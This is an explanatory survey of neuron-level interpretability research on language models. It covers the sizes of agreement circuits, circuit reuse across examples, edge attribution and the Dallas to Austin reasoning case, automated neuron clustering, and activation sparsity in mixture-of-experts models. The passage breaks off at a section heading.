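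A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. If two neurons are redundant, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness of 1, the worst possible score. Both measures are ratios of averages, so a circuit can score well overall and fail on individual sentences. If its logit difference is 7.7 on one sentence and −0.5 on another, the average is 3.6 and faithfulness is 0.89, even though the circuit favors the wrong verb in the second sentence.

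Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average. If a neuron has an activation of 4.8 after singular subjects and 5.2 after plural ones, mean ablation sets it to 5.0, which removes the information about number and little else. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5.0, which later layers may depend on for reasons unrelated to number. A circuit may then have to include this neuron just to keep the model working. Zero can also be a value that the neuron never takes on real text, so the test partly measures how the model behaves in an artificial state.

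### The agreement benchmark and its first neuron baseline

*Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced the benchmark that most of this work uses. It has four types of sentence, each paired with a counterfactual in which the relevant noun changes between singular and plural:

| Type | Original | Right verb | Counterfactual | Right verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
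| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

In the last two types, another noun stands between the subject and its verb, so the model cannot just match the verb to the nearest noun. Arora and colleagues test each circuit on 40 pairs that they did not use for ranking, so a circuit that relies only on particular words in the training sentences should do badly.

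The original experiments used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and suggested that circuits need far more neurons than SAE features. Fewer than 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 "neurons" accounted for only half. Ablating a few features eliminated the behaviour, whereas the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

But a footnote in *Sparse Feature Circuits* defines a neuron as any direction aligned with the coordinates of the model's internal vectors, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity". The baseline's units were coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. None of these is an MLP neuron in the sense used here, and a change of axes could alter how many of them matter. The same caveat applies to the paper's human ratings of interpretability. On a scale from 0 to 100, volunteers with a machine learning background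 rated the top features for agreement across a relative clause 62.3 on average, and the top "neurons" 30.2.

The feature circuits had limits too. The researchers left the first two layers intact when they measured faithfulness, because units there tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences contain different words from the training sentences. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause was small enough to annotate by hand, with 86 nodes, but its faithfulness was 0.21, which means it captured about a fifth of the behaviour.

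### Two hundred neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) repeated the comparison on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added the missing baseline, MLP activations before the down projection. They took learned features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with one set each for MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. Each SAE has 32,768 features, eight times the number of coordinates in its input.

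When integrated gradients was used to rank components, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar scores. The model has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of its 32 layers) but only 131,072 MLP output coordinates per token, so the number of candidates can't explain the difference.

The down projection explains why a circuit of neurons can be smaller than a circuit of MLP output coordinates. Suppose a single neuron distinguishes plural from singular subjects. Its contribution to the MLP output is a multiple of one vector, which will normally have nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. A circuit of neurons can include this contribution with one node, but a circuit of output coordinates needs thousands, because each coordinate contains only a small part of it, mixed with parts of every other neuron's contribution. Arora and colleagues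 also found that scores for neurons are more spread out, with more extreme values, so fewer neurons are needed to reach the same total. The highest-scoring neurons come from many layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates are concentrated in the last two.

With integrated gradients, neurons still performed somewhat worse than SAE features. RelP closed the gap to the SAEs on MLP outputs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The paper's abstract rounds the number needed to control the behaviour to about 10².

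Those 200 are nodes, so a neuron counts once for each token position where it appears. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19, which responds to plural subjects, counts three times because it appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". The phrase has six tokens in Llama's vocabulary, including the marker that opens every text. That gives about 2.75 million possible nodes, of which 200 are less than 0.01%.

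The positions of the nodes in this larger circuit make linguistic sense. At the subject and the preposition after it, Arora and colleagues found mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural, such as neuron 4140 in layer 17, which is active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons are in the last layers and relate more to the verb's number.

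The main findings also held under several other conditions:

- **Unpaired data.** When the researchers ranked neurons without counterfactual sentences, MLP neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other coordinates, and RelP again needed fewer of them than integrated gradients.
- **Zero ablation.** With unpaired rankings, setting ablated units to zero instead of their averages didn't change the outcome. MLP neurons were the sparsest of the representations tested.
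- **Gemma 2.** In the version with 2 billion parameters, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The 9-billion version showed the same pattern, with neurons much sparser than output coordinates.

The Gemma results are stronger evidence that neurons differ from output coordinates than that neurons match SAEs. Arora and colleagues describe Gemma's neurons only as "competitive" and as approaching the SAEs' performance.

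### How fair the comparison is

Each experiment ablates only one kind of unit. When the units are MLP neurons, the attention blocks and the direct path from the input words to the output keep running. The 200 neurons therefore account for nearly all of what the MLPs contribute to the choice between singular and plural verbs. The model also needs attention to move the information that "secretaries" is plural to the end of the sentence, and the neurons don't explain how that happens. If an attention-only path favoured the right verb, its effect would be included in `m(none)`, and the formula would subtract it.

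A neuron circuit and a circuit of residual stream features aren't directly comparable, even if they have the same number of nodes. Everything the model computes travels through the residual stream, so ablating it at every layer also cuts off attention, and the remaining features have to carry all the information. The like-for-like comparison is with SAEs on MLP outputs, where the claim of equal sparsity is best supported.

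Counting nodes understates the size of SAE circuits that include error terms. Arora and colleagues followed the benchmark's default, which allows an SAE's reconstruction error at a layer and position to enter the circuit as a single node. In Llama 3.1 8B, such a node contains 4,096 numbers, against one for a neuron, and no feature description explains any of them. Neurons kept up with SAEs in Llama even though the SAE circuits had this advantage. *Sparse Feature Circuits* warns that error terms can't be fairly compared with neurons, and therefore also reports results without them. In Pythia-70M, removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for MLPs and attention did less damage.

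Llama had SAEs of only one width, and wider ones might have produced smaller circuits. A test on Gemma 2 2B reduces this concern, since circuit size did not differ significantly between SAEs with about 16,000 features and SAEs with about 65,000. A different way of training SAEs might still produce smaller circuits.

The narrow range of sentences is a more serious limitation. All four types test one grammatical contrast, in short sentences whose words line up position by position. The types aren't independent tests either, since in Pythia-70M the feature circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of their features. In real text the subject's position varies, so a neuron that tracks the subject would matter at different positions in different sentences, and position-specific averages would no longer be meaningful.

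The agreement circuit may also be so small partly because the task is simple. The model chooses between only two outcomes, and a neuron that separates singular from plural is useful in every sentence of the benchmark. For addition, by contrast, Arora and colleagues found neurons in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that influence the answer mainly when the sum ends in a particular digit, such as 7. Each of these can matter in only about a tenth of all problems, so a circuit for addition in general would need separate neurons for different answers.

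### Whether the same neurons recur

Faithfulness on held-out sentences shows that a fixed set of neurons is enough on average, but different sentences may depend on different neurons in that set, and the neurons may also matter for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both possibilities in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

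For each task, they ranked units separately on 1,000 examples, using both RelP and IG-inputs, the version of integrated gradients that interpolates between two input texts. The top 10% of units on an example formed that example's circuit. Units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task circuit. Unlike in the agreement experiments, a neuron counted once however many positions it was active at, because the researchers added up its scores over the whole text. They then took three measurements:

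- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.
- **Necessity** compares the accuracy lost by ablating the task circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size and composition. A necessity of 0.5 means that the circuit costs the model half of its original accuracy beyond the damage from the random set.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is ablated.

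The researchers did this for individual MLP neurons and for larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). They measured accuracy on 200 separate examples of each task and ablated units by setting them to zero.

| Measure | Ranking method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | IG-inputs | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | IG-inputs | 0.56 | 0.49 |
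| Mean necessity | RelP | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | IG-inputs | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same large components recur in circuits from example to example, but they barely distinguish between tasks, partly because every task circuit contains many of the same MLP blocks. By contrast, most neurons in one example's circuit are missing from the task circuit, but ablating the task circuit hurts performance on that task much more than ablating another task's circuit does.

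Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped. Two tasks shared at most 19% of the neurons in either circuit, except for the easy and hard science questions, which shared between 35% and 56%. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the specificity gaps for neurons grew to 36.1 points for IG-inputs and 30.7 for RelP, so the pattern doesn't depend on the artificial state that zero ablation creates.

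A reuse of 4% can be consistent with a small shared circuit, because the figure depends heavily on the size of the circuits. The top 10% in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 neurons. Suppose the same 200 neurons did all the important work on every example, and the other 23,800 were different each time because their scores were mostly noise. Reuse would then be only 200 / 24,000, or 0.8%, even though the core never changed. Random circuits would have almost no reuse, because a neuron with a 10% chance of selection would almost never appear in half of 1,000 circuits. The observed 4% is therefore far above chance, and the necessity of about 0.5 shows that many of the recurring neurons matter.

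Another result in the paper is harder to reconcile with a universal core. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in at least 85% of examples instead of half, necessity for neuron circuits fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. If the model relied mainly on the same few hundred neurons for every example, those neurons would have met the stricter requirement, and ablating them would still have caused heavy damage. For these tasks, much of the model's computation seems to depend on neurons that many examples use but some don't. The ablations remove only the shared neurons and leave the rest of the model running, so they test whether those neurons are needed, not whether they would be enough on their own.

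Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani studied the same task using SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. A drop of 12 makes the name about 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name vary from one example to the next. In cases like this, searching for units that recur across examples misses the ones that determine the answer.

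SAE features don't generally solve the problem. These are the results for both kinds of unit in Gemma 2 2B, ranked by IG-inputs:

| Measure | MLP neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Reuse for addition | 4% | 41% |
| Mean specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Mean size of the task circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

Addition accounts for most of the difference in reuse between features and neurons. On the other tasks, features recur only slightly more often than neurons, and a wider SAE did not raise their reuse on the three tasks where the researchers tried one. Features are also no more task-specific than neurons.

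Much of the features' apparent tenfold advantage in circuit size comes from the design of the experiment. On each example, between 10,700 and 31,100 of the 425,984 features had a nonzero score, and the researchers kept the top 10% of these. A feature circuit for one example therefore had roughly 1,100 to 3,100 members, against about 24,000 for neurons, even before any selection for units that recurred across examples. The features also came from the residual stream, and the researchers left the SAE errors in place during ablation, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that neurons and features of MLP outputs give circuits of similar size.

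Specificity also has limits. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's circuit removed between 26% and 31% of the accuracy on addition, the colour questions and both sets of science questions. Larger circuits were less specific. When the circuits for single examples contained the top 30% of neurons, the gap across all five models fell to 18.1 points for IG-inputs and 14.8 for RelP. Five of the six tasks don't resemble subject-verb agreement, and none tests another use of grammatical number. For example, a neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages could well help the model choose between "this" and "these", but a comparison with addition wouldn't reveal it.

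The same task can also have more than one neuron circuit. IG-inputs and RelP often selected different neurons for the same task in the same model. Of the neurons that appeared in at least one of the two circuits, an average of only 16% appeared in both. If the circuits are the same size, each shares a little over a quarter of its neurons with the other. Some of this disagreement comes from errors in the rankings, but a model with redundant neurons could also have several small circuits that work.

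Even with these caveats, the result for Llama 3.1 8B holds in a narrower sense: about 200 nodes are enough for the MLPs' part in one contrast, averaged over sentences with a fixed structure. Calling them the model's mechanism for agreement would also require evidence that individual sentences rely on the same neurons and that the circuit still works in ordinary prose. Existing methods make the first easy to check, by ranking the neurons separately for each of the 40 test sentences and counting how many of the 200 reappear. If most do, the low reuse in other tasks probably reflects the variety of their answers. If few do, each sentence uses a different part of the circuit, and describing the whole circuit would not explain how the model handled any one sentence.

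## Connecting neurons into a chain of reasoning

To find out whether a language model reasons in steps, researchers have to measure how its neurons influence one another. For example, when a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may first work out that the state is Texas. A neuron that responds to Texas and a neuron that promotes "Austin" may both rank highly, but a ranked list doesn't show whether one affects the other.

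### Scoring the edges

Arora and colleagues do this with the same modified gradients they use for ranking. For a source neuron s and a target neuron t in a later layer, the edge score is

`edge(s→t) = v_s × ∂v_t/∂v_s`

where `v_s` and `v_t` are the two activations. The backward pass starts at the target neuron instead of at the output, so the score estimates how much of the target's activation came from the source.

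Edge scores for different targets aren't comparable, because a large contribution to a neuron that barely affects the answer matters little. The attribution flow corrects for this:

`flow(s→t) = edge(s→t) / v_t × score(t)`

The division gives the source's share of the target's activation, and `score(t)` is the target's RelP score for the output. The division also corrects the sign when the target's activation is negative. If a target that supports the answer has an activation of −8, and a source contributes −1 of it, the edge score is negative even though the source helps the answer. The share is 1/8, so the flow is correctly positive.

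The score also depends on whether it includes influence that passes through other neurons. Suppose neurons A, B and C are in layers 5, 10 and 15, and A affects C both directly and through B. A's activation is 2. The gradient is 1.5 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and 0.5 from A to C directly. The total effect of A on C is 2 × (0.5 + 1.5 × 1) = 4. To isolate the direct effect, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP between A and C. This treats B as a constant and leaves 2 × 0.5 = 1.

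If C has a score of 1.6 and B affects the output only through C, the flows are:

| Edge | Edge score | Share of the target's activation | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 3 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| B → C | 4 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| A → C, direct effect | 1 | 1/8 | 0.2 |
| A → C, total effect | 4 | 1/2 | 0.8 |

With direct effects, A and B together account for 5 of C's 8 units of activation, and the other 3 come from elsewhere. With total effects, they would seem to account for all 8, because A's influence through B would count twice, in the edge from A and in the edge from B.

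A "direct" edge may still pass through attention, which can carry information from one token to another. So an edge from a neuron at "Dallas" to one at the end of the question doesn't show which attention head moved the information or why that head attended to "Dallas".

Arora and colleagues returned to subject-verb agreement to test the edges. They took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which allow up to about 500,000 edges, and kept only the strongest edges. Direct effects gave better circuits than total effects or integrated gradients, reaching over 80% faithfulness with a tenth of the candidate edges. The paper equates this tenth with about 100,000 edges, but a tenth of 500,000 is 50,000. Even 50,000 edges would mean at least 50 per neuron, far too many to read.

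The test also gives only weak evidence about individual edges. As the paper describes it, the researchers ablate a neuron when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, but a neuron that isn't ablated keeps every connection it had in the model. A random tenth of the edges would therefore leave nearly every neuron in place, and could score about as well as all 1,000 neurons together. The result suggests that the strongest edges run between important neurons, but doesn't show that the discarded edges are unimportant. Testing a single edge would require changing the source neuron and checking whether the target changes by the predicted amount.

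### From Dallas to Austin

The main case study uses the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The reply already begins with "Answer:", so the model has to get from Dallas to Austin without writing "Texas" first. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides a circuit for comparison, found by using cross-layer transcoders to study the same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

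Arora and colleagues ranked neurons without counterfactual questions and kept those whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand. These were always active and appeared in every dataset's circuits at many token positions, so they didn't seem to provide task-specific information.

Leaving out the 12 neurons makes the graph easier to read, but they aren't negligible. Seven of them reappear in the paper's results on another task, predicting a user's gender, with average scores between about 3% and 13.5% of the total. Several of those scores separate non-binary users from the rest almost perfectly, but this doesn't prove the neurons carry information about gender, because a neuron with a constant activation gets a new score whenever the gradient changes. The results do suggest that the published circuits omit some large contributions.

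For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). Some neurons fit their group's name only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

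The six groups match categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units, which Arora and colleagues call striking. But much of the match could come from how the 23 neurons were chosen from 257, since anyone choosing with the published categories in mind would probably find neurons that fit most of them. The match shows that Llama has neurons related to each step, but not that those neurons do most of the computation.

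Steering gives stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in one group by a factor and checked whether the answer changed. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 2 doubles their activations, and a negative factor reverses the sign. With one factor between −4 and 4 for each group, steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. This is the best sign of an intermediate step, because weakening Texas shouldn't produce another state's capital if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The wide range of factors makes the test easier to pass, since each group has many chances to change the answer. A factor of −4 can also push neurons to values they may never take on real text.

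One of these changes required only a single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23. It has the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its negative pole responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Varying its activation from zero to twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

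An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which took about 20 hours, also found that changing a few neurons could change the answer. The researcher compared the Dallas question with one about San Francisco, ranked neurons by attribution patching, and copied the highest-ranked neurons' values from the San Francisco question into the Dallas question at the last token. In 9 of 12 runs, the model then gave "Sacramento" a higher probability than "Austin", and in some of these runs changing only five neurons in layers 18 to 25 was enough. Neurons in the first nine layers had almost no effect. The researcher called the work exploratory and was unsure whether the result would extend to other tasks or whether people could make sense of the neurons. Because these late neurons are close to the output, changing them can replace the answer without affecting the reasoning that led to it.

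### What a changed answer proves

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines this kind of evidence in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset instead of relying on a ranking.

In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Although the selected neurons count as part of the circuit for capitals by the usual standard, their activations were nearly the same on every question, and the lead barely changed when Yavuz replaced those activations with values from other capital questions. The model depended on this constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal contained information about the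 particular country or city.

Arora and colleagues' steering tests didn't include this control. It matters most for neurons like 8079, which seem to have the same role in every question. Switching off such a neuron can show that the model needs it to name a capital, but not that it helps select Austin over Sacramento. There is stronger evidence that the "Texas" group helps select the answer, because steering it changed which state's capital the model gave.

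Yavuz's other experiment used chains such as *The Lion King* → Simba → Scar, where Scar is the answer to the full question and Simba is the intermediate step. For each chain, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model is asked only for the main character. The model's answer then began with the intermediate name in 9 of 11 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Intervening on random neurons never changed the answer.

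This result is less decisive than it sounds because the unmodified models solved only a little over half of the 20 chains, and their typical mistake was to stop at the intermediate name. A model may therefore answer "Texas" instead of "Austin" when anything disrupts the last step. Activations from a different chain also cut the right answer's lead by a median of 85% to 92%, so part of the effect was general disruption.

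Between one and eight of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the chain. In 17 of the 28 chains where changing all 12 worked, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer alone. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less confident" after seeing some of the results. A small group of neurons that changes an answer may therefore be one of several that could, so it is risky to call any one of them the place where a reasoning step happens.

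### Sums, antonyms and guesses about the user

Arora and colleagues applied the same method to three other tasks. They searched for neurons whose scores tracked a known property of the examples, rather than reading through each circuit. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a neuron scores higher on a random example with the property than on a random example without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, and both 1 and 0 mean perfect separation.

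The addition task covered all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, at least one neuron had an AUROC above 0.9 or below 0.1. Neuron 11237 in layer 28, for example, contributes an average of 3.7% of the total logits when the sum ends in 2 and almost nothing otherwise. To check that the search wouldn't find patterns where none existed, the researchers also looked for neurons that track the sum's remainder when divided by each number from 2 to 9. They found one for 2 and one for 5, which both divide 10, and nothing close for 3, 7 or 9. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

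No one would have found these neurons by reading their descriptions. Neuron 10436 in layer 28, for example, helps when a sum ends in 7, but its description is about years such as 2017. The neuron may well respond to both, so a description based on ordinary text can be reasonable and still omit what a neuron does in the task being studied.

The antonym prompts asked for the opposite of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language, and tens tracked the word or the kind of quality, such as temperature. Language neurons occurred at every depth, with many in the last layers. Neurons for particular words were in the early and middle layers, and those for kinds of quality were only in the middle. One neuron in the last layer supplied 24% of the total logits on Hindi prompts and none on the others, but the researchers found no single neuron that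 controlled the output language. They also found no neuron for the relation "opposite of", so the graph has good candidates for the input and output of the computation but no single unit for the operation that connects them.

In the user-modelling task, a user mentions a fact, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for a made-up Wikipedia infobox. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to the gender field, and traced what the model wrote next. They found neurons with relevant descriptions for all three genders in the data. Neuron 2837 in layer 20, which responds to references to LGBTQ+ people, had an AUROC of 0.999 for non-binary users. But the setup forces the model to name a gender, and a neuron that merely promotes the word "Male" would separate the examples just as well as one that represents the user's inferred gender. Arora and colleagues call the dataset relatively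 contrived and note that the model's inferences have no fixed token position, which makes them hard to find in normal conversation.

### Grouping neurons automatically

Labelled properties aren't available for most behaviours, and the Dallas case relied on researchers who knew what to look for. A full circuit also has too many neurons to read one by one, as the original paper notes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026), by the same team, proposes a way to automate the work. Its system traces a circuit for every prompt in a dataset, groups the neurons that play similar roles, and has language models describe each group.

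ADAG represents a neuron's role on a prompt with two lists of numbers. The input profile estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to each of the top five logits:

`input profile = x_i × ∂v/∂x_i for each token i`

`output profile = v × ∂logit_j/∂v for each logit j`

The usual alternative is to look at the words around the places where a neuron is most active. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in Llama's first three layers. Neurons in later layers depend increasingly on text further back.

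To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. With an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions score zero. ADAG averages the scores over the prompts where both neurons appear, then uses spectral clustering to look for groups of neurons that are similar to each other and less similar to neurons in other groups. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

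With 64 groups for the capitals data, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% of pairs with a standard clustering method. The boundaries between groups were less clear, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 (the score runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when groups overlap). A different number of groups could therefore divide the circuit quite differently.

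To describe each group, ADAG has one language model propose candidate descriptions and another predict the group's profile from each candidate. It keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real values. On eight groups that people had assembled by hand for the Dallas question, ADAG's input descriptions reached an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for a human expert, and its output descriptions reached 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert. The comparison is biased in ADAG's favour because ADAG could keep the best of 20 attempts, as judged by the same model that did the scoring.

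The researchers then switched off each automatically formed group in turn. On the Dallas question, most groups had little effect:

| Group set to zero | Most likely answer | Next most likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin (96.5%) | not reported |
| "capital city first token" | Texas (93.4%) | Oklahoma (3.2%) |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin (52.7%) | Oklahoma (22.1%) |
| "capital city initiation" | Austin (87.9%) | Texas (9.3%) |
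| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin (98.4%) | Texas (1.2%) |

This is stronger evidence for the hand-made circuit than the earlier match with Lindsey and colleagues, because nobody chose the neurons to fit that circuit. The model gets to the state but not its capital without the "capital city first token" group, and it is less certain which state is meant without "Dallas Texas". The last row shows a group that normally pushes the model away from the right answer, which a list of helpful neurons would have missed.

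The pattern for the state is less consistent on other questions. When the answer was Sacramento, switching off the "Los Angeles California" group left the right answer at 89%, a few points below its usual level. Either the model gets the state from other neurons or it relies less on that step. The groups can also help explain a mistake. When the answer is Atlanta, the model usually ranks "Georgia" above "Atlanta", by roughly 63% to 34%, but switching off a group labelled "state name bias" puts "Atlanta" ahead, by 44% to 34%.

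The labels need checking. The same group appears as "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another. Some of the longer descriptions are partly nonsense. For example, the one for the input of "Dallas Texas" mentions both "hard drinks" and Virginia Beach.

ADAG also works on larger models. In Qwen3 32B, it found what the researchers consider a cleaner circuit for the Dallas question. Switching off the "Austin Dallas capital" group in that circuit cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. ADAG is also fast enough for large datasets. It traced all 10,000 addition problems in Llama in about six hours on four GPUs.

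For addition, ADAG sorted the neurons into 256 groups, including interpretable ones for sums near 42 and for even sums. But switching off or doubling any one group in the circuit for 18 + 24 left 42 as the model's top answer. The model seems to combine many partial rules, as Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found for arithmetic, so it can still get the sum right when one is removed. To find out which rules the answer depends on, researchers would have to switch off several groups at once.

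## How many neurons a model needs on each token

Activation sparsity concerns all the neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text, rather than the circuit for one kind of question, such as addition or state capitals. To measure it, researchers run the model on a large sample of text and, on each token, keep only the k neurons with the strongest activations in each layer. They set the others to zero and measure how much the loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

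If k is 2 and a layer's activations are 5.7, −3.1, −0.5 and 0.04, the procedure keeps the first two. The sign doesn't matter, because subtracting a large multiple of a vector changes the residual stream as much as adding it. The procedure selects neurons separately at each token, so it gives a number of neurons rather than a fixed list like a circuit.

### Where to draw the line

In a ReLU network, researchers can simply count the neurons that output zero. Gated neurons almost never do. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) examines a model in which some neurons have gates and others use a squared ReLU. About 86% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with roughly one in 85 million of the gated ones. A gated model therefore has no natural border between active and idle neurons, and researchers have to choose one. The same paper gives the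 cost of removing more and more of the weakest activations from a gated model:

| Activations removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.003% |
| 40% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.14% |
| 64.5% | 0.55% |
| 70% | 0.94% |

As a model uses fewer neurons on each token, its loss hardly rises at first, then climbs faster and faster. A claim about how many neurons the model needs therefore means little unless it states how much the loss is allowed to rise.

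Activation strength is also only a rough guide to a neuron's importance, because it depends on how the neuron's scale is split between its up weights and its output vector. A neuron with modest activations and a long output vector can rank below one that contributes less.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) lets the number of neurons vary from token to token. Its top-p rule keeps the smallest set of neurons whose absolute activations add up to at least a share p of the layer's total. With p = 0.9, a layer with activations of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keeps two neurons, but a layer with five activations of 2 keeps all five. The paper also measures critical sparsity, the largest share of neurons a model can lose while keeping 99% of its accuracy on a set of benchmarks. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models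 tested, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size, though size alone did not determine it.

### Experts, routers and shared experts

The figure at the centre of the recent debate comes from a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In a dense model, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. An MoE layer, as Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* explains, typically replaces this MLP with a collection of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score based on the token's vector, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and converts their scores into weights. The layer's output is

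`out = p_1 E_1(x) + p_2 E_2(x) + …`

where each `E_i(x)` is the output of a chosen expert and `p_i` is its weight. An expert neuron thus adds its activation, times the router's weight, times its fixed vector. Left alone, routers tend to send most tokens to the same few experts, so developers usually add a mechanism during training that balances the load. Some designs also include a shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of the router.

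Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers, each with 256 routed experts and one shared expert, according to the model description in *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*. The router selects eight routed experts per token. Each expert has 512 neurons, so a layer runs 8 × 512 = 4,096 of its 131,072 routed neurons on any one token.

### Goodfire's result

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of these 4,096 neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th or below the 3rd percentile of its own range. Both findings support their argument that short descriptions can capture what neurons do, since a description would mainly have to cover the strong activations.

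Gated neurons can have this pattern because their gates are closed on most tokens. Suppose a neuron's activation has a magnitude of 0.01 on 94% of tokens and 5 on the other 6%, where it is positive half the time and negative the other half. That 6% of tokens then accounts for 97% of the total magnitude the neuron adds to the residual stream.

*Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines one expert in the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This model has the same architecture as Goodfire's, according to a user's post titled *Architectural Comparison*. About 55% of the expert's activation outputs were within 0.003 of zero. When the researchers kept only the strongest 5%, 284 of the expert's 512 neurons were never selected in 2,048 samples of text, while a handful were selected more than 2,000 times each,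 against an average of 235. Even a neuron that is always weak compared with the rest of its layer has a 97th percentile, so a threshold set separately for each neuron can select very different activations from one set for the whole layer.

Some weak activations matter too. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which implies that keeping only the strongest ones damages it. The name fits neurons whose gate and up values are both negative, making their product positive. SiLU, which is applied to the gate value, never falls below about −0.28, so a double-negative neuron with an up value of −5 can reach at most 1.4, while a neuron with an up value of 5 and a gate value of 3 reaches about 14. Ranking by strength therefore tends to remove double negatives whether or not the model needs them.

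### Counting the shared expert

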